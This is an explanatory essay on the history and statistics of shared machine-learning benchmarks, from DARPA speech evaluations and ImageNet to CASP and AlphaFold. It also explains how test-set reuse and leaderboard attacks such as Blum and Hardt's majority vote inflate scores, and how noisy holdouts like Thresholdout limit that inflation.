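# Shared benchmarks and the common task framework: how they correct errors in machine learning and alignment research, and how they mislead

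## What is a shared benchmark, and where did the common task framework come from?

A shared benchmark is a public task on which researchers compare rival methods. Everyone works with the same data, a fixed rule scores each method's output, and the scores usually go into a public ranking. Researchers in machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs learn from examples, report much of their progress as benchmark scores. When they claim that one method recognises speech or labels photographs better than another, they usually mean that it scored higher on a named data set. Machine learning is older than this practice, which took hold in the United States in the second half of the 1980s, in government-funded speech research, after a long period in which American funders had almost abandoned the subject.

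### The parts of a benchmark

Suppose three groups have each written a program that learns to tell spam from legitimate email. Someone collects 1,000 messages and labels each one by hand. The groups receive 800 of them, with the labels, as the training set, which the programs may learn from. The other 200 form the test set and are used only for scoring. The test messages are kept separate because a program could memorise all 800 training messages and label them correctly without learning anything that helps it label new ones. The metric is the rule that produces the score, here the share of test messages that a program labels correctly. If the three programs get 186, 180 and 171 messages right, they score 93%, 90% and 85.5%. A public list of the programs ranked by score is a leaderboard.

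Even in this small example, the metric involves a choice. Most people would rather see some spam than lose a real message, but this metric counts both mistakes equally. Search engine researchers measure two kinds of error separately. Precision falls when the engine returns wrong documents, and recall falls when it misses right ones. But a ranking needs a single number, and Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, observe that research communities combine the two in different ways. They add that leaderboards rarely show error bars. In the spam example, a gap of six messages out of 200 could easily be luck.

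The common task framework puts an organisation around the benchmark. The linguist Mark Liberman (2015), in *Why Human Language Technology (almost) works*, lists its parts as they stood in American speech research:

- a detailed task definition and evaluation plan, which the organisers draw up in consultation with the researchers and publish before anything else;
- automatic scoring software, which a neutral agency writes, maintains and publishes at the start of the project;
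- shared training data, together with "development test" data on which groups can check their own systems as they build them;
- "evaluation test" data, which the organisers withhold and bring out only for periodic public evaluations.

*Reflections on 30 Years of Language Resource Development and Sharing* (Cieri, Liberman and colleagues, 2022) also includes the workshop that normally closes each cycle. At the workshop, teams explain what they changed and how much each change helped, and discuss the evaluation criteria as well as the results.

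### Pierce's complaints

Much of this design was a response to John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs. He had supervised the team that built the first transistor and overseen the development of the first communications satellite, so other people took his opinion of their engineering seriously. In 1966 he chaired the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which reported to the National Academy of Sciences on machine translation. The committee thought others had overestimated the demand for translation and that human translators could meet it, as Cieri and colleagues recount. Readers took longer to read machine output and understood less of it, and paying someone to correct it first made it more expensive than ordinary human translation. The committee recommended supporting linguistics as a science and, for translation, hard-headed spending on short-range goals.

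According to Liberman, funders inferred an unstated message from the ALPAC report, and American funding for machine translation fell to zero for more than 20 years. Cieri and colleagues quote a milder assessment, that the report virtually ended American research on the subject for more than a decade.

Pierce was less diplomatic than the committee when he wrote to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America* in his own name in 1969, under the title "Whither Speech Recognition?". He claimed that no machine could take general dictation unless it had an intelligence and a knowledge of English comparable to a native speaker's. He also criticized the conduct of the field, summing up its work as "an experience, not an experiment". He wrote that speech recognition attracted money through glamour and deceit, much as schemes for turning water into gasoline did. In his view, its practitioners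 behaved like "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers", trusting private inspiration or untested rules. They spent years on elaborate systems that did very little or failed in obscure ways, without anyone gaining any "simple, clear, sure knowledge".

In the early 1970s, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the American military, tried again with a programme on speech understanding. Its sponsors considered the programme a failure and cut it off after three years. According to Liberman, there was no American funding for research on speech recognition or machine translation from 1975 to 1986. He must mean public funding, because IBM kept a speech group going throughout.

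### Wayne's design

By the mid-1980s many research managers shared Pierce's low opinion of the field, though plenty of people still wanted the technology and thought it possible in principle. Charles Wayne, on loan to DARPA from the National Security Agency, had an idea for a programme that would avoid Pierce's complaints. According to Liberman, Wayne answered the complaint about glamour and deceit by having a neutral agency apply a well-defined metric to data that all the groups shared. Groups could then no longer choose their own speakers, sentences or definition of success. The agency was the National Bureau of Standards, which became the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 1988. Because Pierce had also complained that nobody learned anything, Wayne required the participants to reveal their methods to the sponsor and to one another when the results came out.

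One can extend Liberman's pairing a little further. Withholding the evaluation data addressed the problem of the mad inventor, whose system now had to work on sentences he had not heard while building it. But the design did not address Pierce's scientific claim, because if recognition did require a native speaker's understanding, careful evaluation would not supply it.

Funders liked the framework for its accounting. Church and Hestness believe that no other sort of programme could have won money in America at the time. Researchers, they say, had used up the funders' patience by promising more in each proposal than in the last, then declaring all the old problems solved at the end of the round and moving on to something more ambitious. Church had wanted to work on labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on, but colleagues told him that the field had already solved this, along with the whole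 of syntax. He presented a working system anyway, in 1988, and the audience was pleased to see something that stood up to a credible test.

Wayne usually gets the credit for the framework, but the documents suggest he should share it. Liberman dates the idea to 1985. AI Magazine (2020), in its introduction to a history by Wayne and Liberman, lists Wayne's terms as a DARPA programme manager as 1988 to 1992 and 2001 to 2005. In February 1986 the speech programme's manager was Commander Allen Sears, a naval officer, according to the workshop record *Speech Recognition*, edited by Baumann (1986). Sears told the participants that the essence of the programme was cooperation and that each group should adopt whatever worked, whoever had built it. Fred Jelinek, a guest from IBM, warned him that the "not-invented-here" habit is hard to break. Sears also announced that David Pallett of the National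 Bureau of Standards would manage performance evaluation and data collection, so a neutral scorer had been named two years before Wayne's first listed term. Wayne may well have designed the scheme, but others began running it.

Church and Hestness point out that researchers on document search had been promoting shared tasks since the 1960s. These tasks typically start from one library of documents, a set of queries, and human judgments of which documents answer which query. DARPA's addition was to make such testing a condition of its funding.

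### Pallett's argument and the first tests

Pallett had made the technical case in 1985, in an article in the bureau's journal that Liberman quotes. Pallett conceded that nobody could yet specify a definitive test that would fully characterise a speech recogniser. But if researchers tested with widely available recordings, followed procedures similar to other people's, and documented everything, the results would have "informative, though limited, predictive power". Outsiders could learn very little from a result if the laboratory had used recordings that no one else could obtain and had documented its procedure poorly.

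The first DARPA tests on this plan took place in March 1987 at two sites, Carnegie Mellon University and the company BBN. *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* (Pallett, 1987) sets out the rules. The material came from the Resource Management corpus, a collection of spoken sentences about ships and naval operations that Texas Instruments had recorded. The bureau chose 100 sentences for each of two kinds of system: ten from each of ten speakers for systems meant to work with any voice, and 25 from each of four speakers for systems that first learn a particular voice. The original plan had been 1,200, but in January the participants agreed that processing so many would take too long. The sites were to run their 100 sentences both with a grammar that restricted which words could follow which and without one, so that the system had to choose from roughly a thousand words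 at every step.

Visitors also went to both sites and read 30 sentences each into the same model of microphone that Texas Instruments had used. The systems were slow and got through three to five sentences in the half hour set aside for live recognition.

Much of the document deals with what counts as a word. "It's" and "San Diego" each counted as one word, but "Bering Strait" counted as two. A sentence was correct only if the system got every word right and neither added nor dropped any. Each laboratory had to calculate its percentage of correct sentences out of all the sentences, including any its system had failed to parse. If two laboratories had used different rules, their percentages would not have been comparable.

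These tests did not yet meet every item on Liberman's list. Each site could use its own scoring software, and the bureau collected the results afterwards, partly to evaluate alternative scoring programs. Both sites also had the full set of 2,200 sentence texts that the test sentences came from, and some of their grammars fitted that set, including the test sentences. Pallett forbade anyone to tune a system by running it repeatedly on the test material, but he allowed exceptions for comparing grammars, algorithms and system architectures. He acknowledged in writing, at this first evaluation, that the exceptions were broad enough to limit the material's future use, because such extensive use "constitutes training on test material".

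### Objections, and what changed

Liberman recalls that two groups disliked the new regime. The first, followers of Pierce, borrowed his image and replied that you cannot turn water into gasoline, no matter what you measure. They were right that measuring a hopeless project precisely does not make it feasible. But this was a weaker argument against funding the tests, because several years of flat scores would have been the best evidence for their scepticism.

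The researchers resented the loss of dignity and freedom. They felt they were back in first grade, being told exactly what to do and then tested over and over. But the scoring software was automatic and public, so groups could run it privately on their development data, and people who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour. Groups without DARPA money also began to join the evaluations.

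Liberman shows the change in ordinary practice by comparing two conferences. At the first Conference on Applied Natural Language Processing, in 1983, none of the 34 presentations used a published data set or a formal evaluation metric. At the 2010 annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, all 274 presentations used published data and published evaluation methods, and a few also introduced new data or metrics. The two meetings were of different kinds, and Liberman took part in the movement whose success he is measuring, but these facts explain little of a shift from none to all. Church and Hestness date the change more narrowly, saying that evaluation sections were unusual in papers in the early 1990s and had become the norm ten years later.

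### From speech to images

In 1992 DARPA supported the founding of the Linguistic Data Consortium at the University of Pennsylvania to distribute shared data. The consortium now offers more than 900 collections of speech and text. The format for such collections was already settled in TIMIT, an early collection from the DARPA programme whose first prototype dates from December 1988. The textbook chapter *Datasets* describes TIMIT as about five hours of speech from 630 American speakers reading ten sentences each, on a CD-ROM with a fixed split between training and test data.

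Machine learning outside speech got its common data more informally. In 1987 David Aha, a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, put the data sets he had been collecting on a public server. This became the UCI Machine Learning Repository, which has grown to more than 500 data sets, mostly tables of a few hundred or a few thousand rows. Its most popular data set gives measurements of 150 iris flowers, 50 from each of three species, and the task is to identify the species. Researchers adopted the repository because it was easy to use and let them compare their results with earlier ones. It had no evaluation plan, neutral scorer or withheld data.

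MNIST, which Yann LeCun and colleagues introduced in 1998, consists of 28-by-28-pixel black-and-white images of handwritten digits, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The digits came from an earlier NIST release in which Census Bureau employees had written the training examples and high-school students the test examples. LeCun and his colleagues mixed the two sources before splitting them again, so that programs would be trained and tested on digits from both groups. LeCun kept an informal leaderboard on his personal website. In February 1999, the error rates listed there ranged from 12.0% for a simple linear classifier to 0.7% for a neural network system.

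CIFAR-10, released by the University of Toronto in 2009, tests the recognition of objects instead of digits. It contains 60,000 colour photographs, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes: aeroplanes, cars, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. Each class has 5,000 training images and 1,000 test images. Like MNIST, it came with the answers to its test set, so anyone could score a program themselves as often as they liked.

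ImageNet is far larger, and the name refers to both a database and a benchmark. Researchers began to release the database in 2009. They took nouns from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges English words in a hierarchy of concepts, searched the web and the photo site Flickr for matching pictures, and paid about 49,000 online workers in 167 countries to check whether each picture matched its noun. By late 2011 the database had about 32,000 categories. Most people use the name to mean the benchmark, which comes from the 2012 edition of a competition held every year from 2010 to 2017. It uses only 1,000 of the categories, with about 1.2 million training images. *Datasets* counts 118 breeds of dog among these categories but only three kinds of person (groom, baseball player and scuba diver). The organisers withheld the labels of the official test images, as the DARPA evaluations had done. They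 also published 50,000 labelled validation images for development, which most papers came to use as their test set.

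## How does a common test set settle competing claims?

Suppose two companies each claim to sell the best spam filter. One says its filter sorts 97% of messages correctly, and the other says its filter catches 95% of spam. Both figures may be true, but a customer still couldn't tell from them which filter to buy.

### Four things to argue about

One difficulty is that the companies tested their filters on different mail. The first used its own staff's mail, in which one message in twenty is spam, so a program that let everything through would score 95%. The second used an address that attracts crude, repetitive spam. When both filters sort the same messages, neither can score higher just because its mail was easier to sort.

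The metrics also differ, since the 97% covers all messages and the 95% covers only spam. The second metric ignores any legitimate messages the filter deleted, so a program that deleted everything would score 100%. Fixing a single metric in advance ends this argument, even if nobody thinks the metric is perfect.

Each company also scored its own program. Its staff decided whether a newsletter the customer had once signed up for counted as spam, and whether to count messages the program failed to open. People who make fifty such decisions while hoping for a good result will probably get one, even if they are honest. A neutral scorer makes each decision once and applies it to every company's program.

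Lastly, the filters may have worked under different conditions. Perhaps one was trained on ten million messages and had access to the customer's address book, while the other was trained on ten thousand and had only the text of each message. Training both filters on the same data and restricting them to the same information removes most of this difference. If a contest allows extra training data, a higher score may be due to the data and not the method.

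The companies now have only the difference between their two scores to discuss. Either can still object that the test was poor, but the objection is more convincing if made before the results are known.

### The time between a claim and its refutation

Liberman gives three reasons why this arrangement worked in speech research. All of them shortened the time that a wrong claim could survive.

Funding could start because the projects were hard to fake, and continue because funders could measure progress over time. The speech-understanding programme of the early 1970s had run for three years before its sponsors gave up on it. With two evaluations a year, a group that promised a better recogniser had to produce it within about six months.

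The next reason is that researchers could test themselves hourly instead of waiting for the official evaluation. They could change something, run the scoring program, and keep the change if the score went up, which Liberman calls hill climbing. They could reject a bad idea within an hour, often before anyone outside the laboratory had heard of it. Half a year has more than 4,000 hours, so a group could test many ideas between two official evaluations.

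The third reason is the culture that developed once groups shared methods and results on common data. A rival could try a promising technique on the same recordings and see whether it brought the same gain. In fields without this habit, checking is slow. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025) cites a large analysis of replication in psychology that found 38% of the shared code unusable and only 31% of the workflows reproducible. When a check takes weeks of work and may fail for mundane reasons, few people will attempt it, and a wrong result can stand for years.

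Liberman thinks this cultural change probably mattered more than the spread of digital text or the new statistical methods. That is hard to establish, because all three arrived over the same decades and computers also got much faster. He also observes that progress came mostly through many small improvements, with a gain of 1% "a reason to break out the champagne". To make progress this way, researchers have to be able to tell a 1% gain from luck.

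### When is a gap more than luck?

If two image classifiers, A and B, score 90% and 91% on the same 10,000 test images, the simplest way to judge the gap is to treat the scores as if they came from two separate random samples. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error in a score, is √(p(1 − p)/n) for a score p on n images, which is 0.300 percentage points for A and 0.286 for B. The standard error of the difference is √(0.300² + 0.286²), or 0.415 points, so the gap of one point is about 2.4 standard errors. Two equally good classifiers would differ by at least that much in roughly one comparison in 60. For a single comparison, this is fair evidence that B is better, but a field that makes thousands of comparisons will see many gaps this large by chance.

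The samples are not separate, however. Both classifiers saw the same images, and one can go through them image by image. Suppose the results are these:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **A right** | 8,900 | 100 |
| **A wrong** | 200 | 800 |

The classifiers are both right or both wrong on 9,700 images, so only the other 300, where exactly one is right, help in choosing between them. If A and B were equally good, each of the 300 would be a coin toss, and B would be right on about 150, with a standard error of 8.7 (half the square root of 300). B was right on 200, which is 50 more than expected, or about 5.8 standard errors. Chance would produce a difference that large about once in a hundred million comparisons.

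Both calculations use the same scores. Pairing helps because the classifiers tend to fail on the same difficult images, and the comparison cancels out that shared difficulty. If their mistakes had been unrelated, only A would have been right on about 810 images and only B on about 910, and the paired calculation would have given 2.4 again. To match the paired result with separate samples, each classifier would need about 57,000 images. But the paired calculation requires a record of which images each classifier got right, which a leaderboard that lists only percentages does not include.

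Both calculations also rest on assumptions about the test set. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) distinguishes the empirical error, the average over the test examples, from the expected error, the average over unlimited new examples from the same source. Researchers measure the first to estimate the second. The paper gives three conditions that are together sufficient for this inference: the test data are independent of the models, the examples are independent draws from one distribution, and there are enough of them. The arithmetic above addresses only the last condition. If the makers of B had chosen it because it did well on these 10,000 images, the 5.8 would be too generous.

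### ImageNet in 2012

The result of the 2012 ImageNet challenge was clear without a careful significance test. Each program had to label 100,000 test photographs, choosing from 1,000 categories. Many photographs show more than one object, so a program could make five guesses for each, and it made an error only if none matched the official label.

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, of the University of Toronto, won with an error rate of 15.3%. The runner-up, a University of Tokyo group using hand-designed image features, had 26.2%. Even without pairing, the gap is about 60 standard errors. The winning error rate had been 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011, so the 2012 runner-up roughly matched the previous year's winner. The Toronto group's best entry used extra pictures from the wider ImageNet database, which might have made the comparison unfair, but its entry without them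 still had an error rate of 16.4%.

The winning program, later called AlexNet, was a neural network, a program made of layers of simple units that learns from examples by adjusting the strengths of the connections between them. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao, Lu and Li, 2026) describes how machine learning researchers had discussed networks with many layers for decades but widely regarded them as impractical to compute and lacking in theoretical elegance. The contest answered the objection about computing, because the Toronto group had trained its network in under a week on two graphics cards of the kind sold for video games. The objection about elegance was left unanswered but came to matter less.

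Opinion shifted quickly but unevenly. A conference devoted to deep learning began in 2013 and within a few years was among the three most influential in machine learning. Bao and colleagues followed the careers of more than 5,000 scientists who had published in leading machine learning venues in the decade before AlexNet. Previously successful scientists and those in established teams adapted more slowly. Researchers who stayed closer to their old topics published more papers, but their work after the shift tended to be cited less. These are associations, and the people who changed direction may have differed in other ways. Still, they suggest that a test can show which method scores higher long before researchers who favored the losing method change what they work on.

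### CASP, where nobody has the answers

Protein researchers avoid a weakness of fixed test sets, such as ImageNet's, by getting new test questions each time. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and biologists have long wanted to compute that shape from the amino acid sequence. Before the 1990s, they usually tested their methods on proteins whose structures were already published. *Assessment of Pharmaceutical Protein–Ligand Pose and Affinity Predictions in CASP16* points out that this can bias predictions towards the known answer, even when researchers are careful.

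The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), held every two years since 1994, makes such tilting very difficult. Laboratories that have solved a structure, or are about to, give the organisers the protein's sequence before publishing the structure. Entrants typically have three weeks to return their predictions, according to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*. Independent assessors who don't know who made each prediction then compare the predictions with the experimental structures, as *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* describes. CASP's current rules (2026) bar assessors from competing in the parts they assess and give no recognition to groups that do not submit a description of their methods.

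*Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* explains the main metric, the global distance test (GDT_TS). The scorer lays the predicted structure over the real one and finds the percentage of backbone carbon atoms, one per amino acid, that lie within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of their true positions. It repeats this for 2, 4 and 8 ångströms and averages the four percentages. A prediction with 60%, 80%, 96% and 100% scores 84.

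In 2018 DeepMind entered AlphaFold, a neural network system, and won. The hardest targets that year were 43 protein domains (parts of proteins that fold independently) that resembled no known structure. By DeepMind's count, AlphaFold predicted 24 of them with high accuracy, while the next best method predicted 14. According to Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models*, the biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi reported a "broad sense of existential angst" among researchers in the field.

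The second version, AlphaFold2, won by much more in 2020. CASP ranks groups by z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations a group's result lies above the average for that target. AlphaFold2's z-scores added up to 244.0 over all the targets, and the runner-up's to 92.1, according to *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough*. A z-score only compares entrants with one another, so a group could get a high total even if all the predictions were poor. GDT_TS provides the evidence that the predictions were good. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median score was above 90 when the organisers took the best prediction for each target. John Moult, who co-founded CASP, called the result "just astonishing" in The Scientist's *How Science Competitions Fuel Biology Breakthroughs*. Two of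 AlphaFold's creators, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry.

Since then, CASP has had almost nothing left to measure on single proteins. The 2024 round drew 110 groups and more than 128,000 submissions, but accuracy on single proteins hardly changed from 2022. Kryshtafovych and colleagues, who organise the contest, believe that most predictions already match experiment to within experimental error. For three targets, an assessor used the predictions to suggest improvements to the experimental structures. When the experimental structures contain errors about as large as those in the predictions, comparing the two can no longer show which entrant is more accurate.

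Other problems remain open, including predicting the structure of complexes of several proteins. Accuracy on these rose enormously in 2022 and apparently a little more in 2024, though the assessor thought the 2024 targets might have been easier. Using new targets in each round keeps entrants from seeing the answers in advance, but it also makes rounds harder to compare.

The organisers have responded by looking for harder targets. In its request for the 2026 round, CASP told laboratories that, as a rule of thumb, a structure is probably too easy if AlphaFold3, the 2024 version, can model it well. One new category covers immune complexes, such as an antibody attached to its target, which current methods often get wrong. The results came out at a conference in Rome at the end of November 2026. Mao and Yang (2026) report in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, written for the Chinese news agency Xinhua,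 that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin came first in several categories, including single proteins and immune complexes. Their information came from the supercomputing centre. The team's system runs several prediction programs side by side and picks the best of the candidate structures. A first place does not by itself show how accurate the winning structures were, and for immune complexes accuracy matters more than rank.

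### What the score contributes, and what code and data contribute

In *Data Science at the Singularity*, Donoho (2023) attributes the speed of machine learning to the combination of data that anyone can download, code that anyone can re-run from start to finish, and challenges with a metric and a public leaderboard. Donoho, a statistician at Stanford, calls this combination "frictionless reproducibility". Where all three are in place, a researcher can run another team's experiment within minutes of hearing about it, then change a piece and run it again.

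Donoho considers what happens when shared data, shared code or a challenge is missing. Without a challenge, outsiders can check an analysis but have no defined task on which to try to beat it. Without shared code, as in the million-dollar Netflix Prize of 2009, everyone learns who won but nobody can build on the winner's program. He warns that the winner of a close contest may have only a set of random tweaks that scored highest because of noise. Without shared data, as in clinical research on confidential patient records, outsiders cannot repeat the result.

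On this account, people have a reason to check one another's work because the score reduces a contribution to a number that rivals want to beat, and the code and data make checking easy. Donoho attributes the "not-invented-here" habit, which Jelinek warned the DARPA groups about in 1986, to papers that left out steps. Attempts to reproduce them were always uncertain, so experienced researchers learned to doubt results from elsewhere.

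Donoho argues largely from examples and from his own decades in the field, and his account fits what happened in CASP only in part. The great jump of 2020 came from DeepMind, which had not yet released its program, so a challenge and a public archive of known structures were enough to produce a breakthrough. Shared code mattered more for later progress. DeepMind released AlphaFold2's code in 2021, and by 2024 the large majority of CASP methods used some version of AlphaFold. In most categories the best group did slightly better than AlphaFold alone. DeepMind released code for running AlphaFold3 in 2024, along with the trained model for academic use, and Scientific American (2026) reports that independent groups have since developed their own versions.

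Since 2022, CASP has run a contest on the structures of RNA, a chain molecule related to DNA. Entrants can adapt the same published programs, but neural networks still do no better there than older methods. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the most likely reason is that the public archive contains far fewer RNA structures to learn from.

### Which method, but not why

A benchmark shows that one method scored higher than another on a particular task, but researchers usually want to conclude more. As Freiesleben and Zezulka argue, they need further assumptions to infer performance on other sets of images from an ImageNet score, and still more to infer progress in image classification generally. Some of these assumptions have held up well. An essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems notes that models that rank higher on ImageNet also tend to rank higher on other data sets,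 although their percentage scores do not carry over.

It is harder to tell from a ranking why the winner won. AlexNet's victory persuaded people that neural networks were the right approach, and drew money and talent to them. Donoho points out that other designs, easier to explain mathematically and needing much less computation, could have delivered the same improvement, as later work showed. He suggests that if someone had entered one of them in 2012, it might have attracted the investment instead. Nobody can check that suggestion, and the later designers had the advantage of knowing what score to aim for. But their work is enough to show that AlexNet's win did not prove such a network was necessary, because the contest compared only the programs people happened to submit.

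The 2024 CASP round raised a similar but smaller question. One group did unusually well on immune complexes by combining an older, physics-based method of fitting molecules together with several versions of AlphaFold and a very large number of trial structures. Kryshtafovych and colleagues called the result encouraging but could not tell how much of the success was due to the physics. Finding out would require running the system on the same targets without the physics-based step.

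## Why should reusing a test set mislead, in theory?

The comparison of classifiers A and B on 10,000 images assumed that nobody had chosen either one for how well it did on those images. Researchers who use one benchmark for years routinely break this assumption. Pallett warned of the danger in 1987 but did not calculate how large the error could become. Computer scientists took up that question in earnest in 2014 and 2015.

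### Models fixed in advance

Suppose someone draws n test items independently and at random from a large source, and a model is right on a share p of everything in that source. The share p is the model's true accuracy, and its test score is an estimate of p. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how often the estimate can be far off:

probability that the score misses p by more than ε ≤ 2e^(−2ε²n)

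The bound holds for any source and any model, as long as the model was fixed before anyone drew the items. With 10,000 items, the right-hand side falls to 5% when ε is 1.36 percentage points. This is conservative, since the usual normal approximation gives about 1 point even at 50% accuracy, where the margin is widest.

Now take k models, all fixed in advance. The chance that at least one of several things happens is at most the sum of their separate chances, a rule known as the union bound. The chance that any of the k scores misses by more than ε is therefore at most 2k·e^(−2ε²n). If we are willing to accept a failure probability of δ, we can solve for the error:

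ε = √( ln(2k/δ) / 2n )

Because k appears only inside a logarithm, the worst error among the k scores grows slowly, as √((log k)/n). With 10,000 items and δ at 5%, this error is 2.3 points for 1,000 models and 3.0 points for a million. If benchmarks worked this way, a field could reuse one test set almost indefinitely.

### The step that fails

Suppose a laboratory tests 20 models, studies the scores, and builds a twenty-first by combining the most successful ones. Hoeffding's inequality does not cover the new model, because the model depends on the test items through those scores, and its results on them are no longer independent draws with average p. For any fixed model, the inequality guarantees that test sets with far too many items the model gets right are rare. But these unrepresentative test sets differ from model to model, and a person who has seen some scores can pick a model for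 which the test set in use is one of them.

Every score reveals a little about the hidden test answers, and whoever receives it can use that information in the next submission. The resulting inflation in scores is called adaptive overfitting. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, note that the problem persists even when the test set is hidden and no test example has leaked into the training data.

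The union bound still applies if we count every model the laboratory might have submitted had the scores come out differently, not just the ones it did submit. If its final choice depends on k yes-or-no facts about earlier scores, there may be 2^k possible final models. Replacing k with 2^k in the bound turns the logarithm of k into a multiple of k, so the error can now grow as √(k/n). For 1,000 such facts and 10,000 items, the formula allows an error of 18.7 points. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, develop this counting into a general method based on the number of bits needed to write down what an analyst has learned from the test set. The fewer bits needed, the less the analyst can overfit to it.

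### A thousand random guessers

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, showed that an attack requiring no knowledge of the problem can produce errors about as large as this upper bound allows.

Suppose a test has 10,000 items whose yes-or-no labels were set by coin tosses. No method can predict these labels, so every model has a true accuracy of exactly 50%. An attacker submits 1,000 sets of random guesses. By luck, the best set scores about 51.6%, and this 1.6-point error is well within the 2.3 points that the formula for fixed models allows. The formula still applies because the attacker could have written all 1,000 sets before seeing any scores.

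The attacker then reverses all the answers of each guesser that scored below half, which turns a score of 49.3%, for example, into 50.7%. Finally, the attacker submits the majority vote of all 1,000 guessers on each item, and this submission scores about 60%.

The arithmetic takes four steps:

1. A random guesser's score has a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 1/(2√n), or 0.5 points. The average distance of a normally distributed quantity from its mean is √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations. After the reversals, the guessers therefore score 50.4% on average.
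2. On any one item, each guesser is now right with probability 1/2 + 0.4/√n. The guessers are independent of one another, so the number of correct votes among k has a mean of k/2 + 0.4k/√n and a standard deviation of √k/2. For 1,000 guessers, these are 504 and about 16.
3. The majority is right if more than k/2 votes are. The mean lies above k/2 by 0.4k/√n, which is 0.8√(k/n) standard deviations.
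4. The expected score of the vote is therefore about Φ(0.8√(k/n)), where Φ is the normal distribution function, the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. With k = 1,000 and n = 10,000 this is Φ(0.25), or 60%.

Each guesser has an advantage of only 0.4 points, far too small to notice, but the vote adds up 1,000 of them. The same formula gives the expected scores for other numbers of guessers on the 10,000 items:

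| Random guessers | Best single guesser | Majority vote | True accuracy of either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50.8% | 51.0% | 50% |
| 100 | 51.3% | 53.2% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 51.6% | 60.0% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 51.9% | 78.8% | 50% |

The second column grows like the square root of a logarithm, and the third grows at first like √(k/n). On new items the vote is right half the time, because the attacker learns nothing from the reversals about labels outside the test set.

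In Blum and Hardt's original version, the attacker discards the guessers that did badly instead of reversing them, which leaves about 500 voters and a score of 57%. The program in Hardt's *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) reverses the bad guessers. No attack could do much better than either version. For yes-or-no labels, Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, give √(k/n) as the order of the largest possible inflation after k exact scores, and show that the worst case is milder with more than two classes.

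Rounding the scores offers little protection, because the attack works as long as they are accurate to about 1/√n, which is one percentage point on a test set of 10,000 items. Kaggle, the machine learning competition host that Blum and Hardt had in mind, rounded scores to five decimal places, which would leave the attack intact on any test set of up to ten billion items. Kaggle's better defence was to compute the public leaderboard from one part of the test set and decide the winner on the rest. When Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 4,000 public and 8,000 private labels, it inflated the public score but not the private one. However, the private labels give a competition one clean result when it closes, and a benchmark that researchers use for a decade has no such closing date.

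### Overfitting without an attacker

Nobody would submit 1,000 sets of coin tosses by accident, so Dwork and colleagues simulated an analyst following a common routine. They modelled the experiment on one that the statistician David Freedman published in 1983. The analyst has 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples, each with 10,000 attributes and a yes-or-no label. The attributes and labels are all random noise.

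The analyst looks for attributes that correlate with the label in the training set, checks each correlation on the held-out set, and keeps only the attributes that pass in both sets with the same sign. The analyst then combines the 500 strongest into a classifier, whose accuracy is above 63% on the held-out set but 50% on fresh data. The mistake was to use the held-out examples both to choose the attributes and to judge the result, when either use alone would have been fine.

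### Answers with noise

The remedy that Dwork and colleagues propose is a "reusable holdout", a program that stands between the analyst and the held-out data. Analysts can do anything they like with the training set but can only send questions about the held-out set. A question asks for an average, such as the share of examples on which a given classifier is right. The program, called Thresholdout, handles each question as follows:

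1. It computes the average on the training set and on the held-out set.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, say 4 points plus or minus some random noise, it returns the training average. The analyst learns only that the two roughly agree.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out average with random noise added, and deducts one from a budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

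The justification comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics about a database without exposing any person's record. An algorithm is ε-differentially private if replacing one record changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of e^ε. This also limits overfitting, because an analyst whose information barely depends on any single test item cannot fit a model to the items' quirks. If an ε-differentially private process produces a model, the chance that the model's exact score on the n test items differs from its true accuracy by more than ε is at most 6e^(−ε²n). This bound is nearly as good as Hoeffding's inequality, and it applies to models that depend on earlier answers. It requires no assumptions about how the analyst thinks, because nothing the analyst does with private answers makes them less private.

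In the simulation, Thresholdout kept the analyst from overfitting. When Dwork and colleagues planted a weak real signal in 20 of the 10,000 attributes, the analyst still found a good classifier. However, the simulation used less noise than their proof requires, and far fewer held-out examples. It used 10,000, while the proof's formula requires about 11 million to answer 1,000 questions to within 4 points, even with a budget of one.

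### The square root of k

The theory is more useful for showing how the size of the test set, n, must grow. Suppose analysts ask k questions, each of which may depend on earlier answers, and want every answer to be correct to within a fixed error. If the organisers return exact averages, the majority vote inflates a score by order √(k/n), so n must grow in proportion to k, which is hardly better than collecting fresh data for every question.

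If the organisers add noise to the scores, n only has to grow roughly as the square root of k. In the majority-vote example, suppose they add noise with a standard deviation of 1.5 points to every score on the 10,000 coin-toss items, three times the chance variation of the scores themselves. The attacker will now often reverse the wrong guessers, so the average advantage drops by about two-thirds and the vote of 1,000 scores about 53% instead of 60%. In general, when the noise is large compared with the chance variation, the inflation is proportional to (√k)/n instead of √(k/n), so it stays constant if n grows as √k.

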